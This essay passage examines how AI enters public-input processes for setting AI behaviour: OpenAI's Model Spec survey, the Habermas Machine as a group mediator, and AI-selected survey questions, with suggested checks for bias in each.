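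OpenAI recorded how much participants used AI in its 2025 survey on its Model Spec. It could have compared heavy users' rankings with light users', but it reports no such comparison. Participants ranked four AI-written answers without first saying what a good answer would be. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a realistic range of opinions. If all four shared an assumption, for instance that parents and children should always talk things through, the rankings couldn't show that participants rejected it, though their written comments might.

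OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes, and a model judged whether the explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI says it didn't show the final proposals to participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. Asking participants about the proposals would have been an easy way to check the models' part in the process.

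The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Science* in 2024, used AI to mediate between people. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and the system predicted which one the members would prefer. Members then criticised that statement, and the model revised it. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

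In this procedure, everyone writes down a view before the AI offers anything, so those first opinions can serve as evidence even if the final statement can't. The later agreement is harder to interpret, because members may have learned from one another through the statement, or the AI may have swayed them by choosing which points to put first. A developer could test for this by giving the same opening opinions to several mediators, some human and some with opposite leanings. If the groups reach similar conclusions whoever mediates, the agreement probably came from their members.

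### Influence through the choice of questions

An AI can also affect a survey without expressing a moral view, by helping to choose its questions. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, trained small language models to imitate the moral judgments of a crowd and of particular individuals. They then selected the dilemmas on which the judgments of the models imitating individuals differed most and gave them to real people, who also disagreed about them, as predicted.

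Deng and colleagues describe this as AI filtering what people see and so biasing how much their judgments vary. A simpler explanation may be that the dilemmas exposed disagreement that already existed, without changing anyone's mind. Either way, the results would mislead a developer. Someone with a model that predicts which questions will divide the public could choose questions that make the same 1,000 parents look deeply split or almost unanimous.

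The choice of prompts also affects the overall rate of agreement. Suppose people agree with a model on 95 per cent of easy prompts and 65 per cent of hard ones. Overall agreement is 80 per cent if half the prompts are easy, but 72.5 per cent if a quarter are. OpenAI chose its prompts in advance and aimed for cases where people might reasonably disagree about the best behaviour. A different set of prompts could therefore have raised or lowered its figure of about 80 per cent agreement.

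A survey can choose different questions for each person. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* used answers from AI-simulated people to prepare a statistical model that selects each participant's next question, because there were no real answers to learn from at the start. The simulated answers aren't counted as anyone's opinion, but they influence which questions people get. If nearly all the simulated parents who value privacy oppose the copying software, the survey may skip that question for a real mother who values privacy but wants the software.

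The developer can guard against this by collecting a long list of questions, including some from parents, teenagers and critics of the company, before it knows how its model answers them. It can then give each participant a random selection. If it also wants to use questions that an AI has picked, it can give those to a random half of the participants and publish both sets of results.
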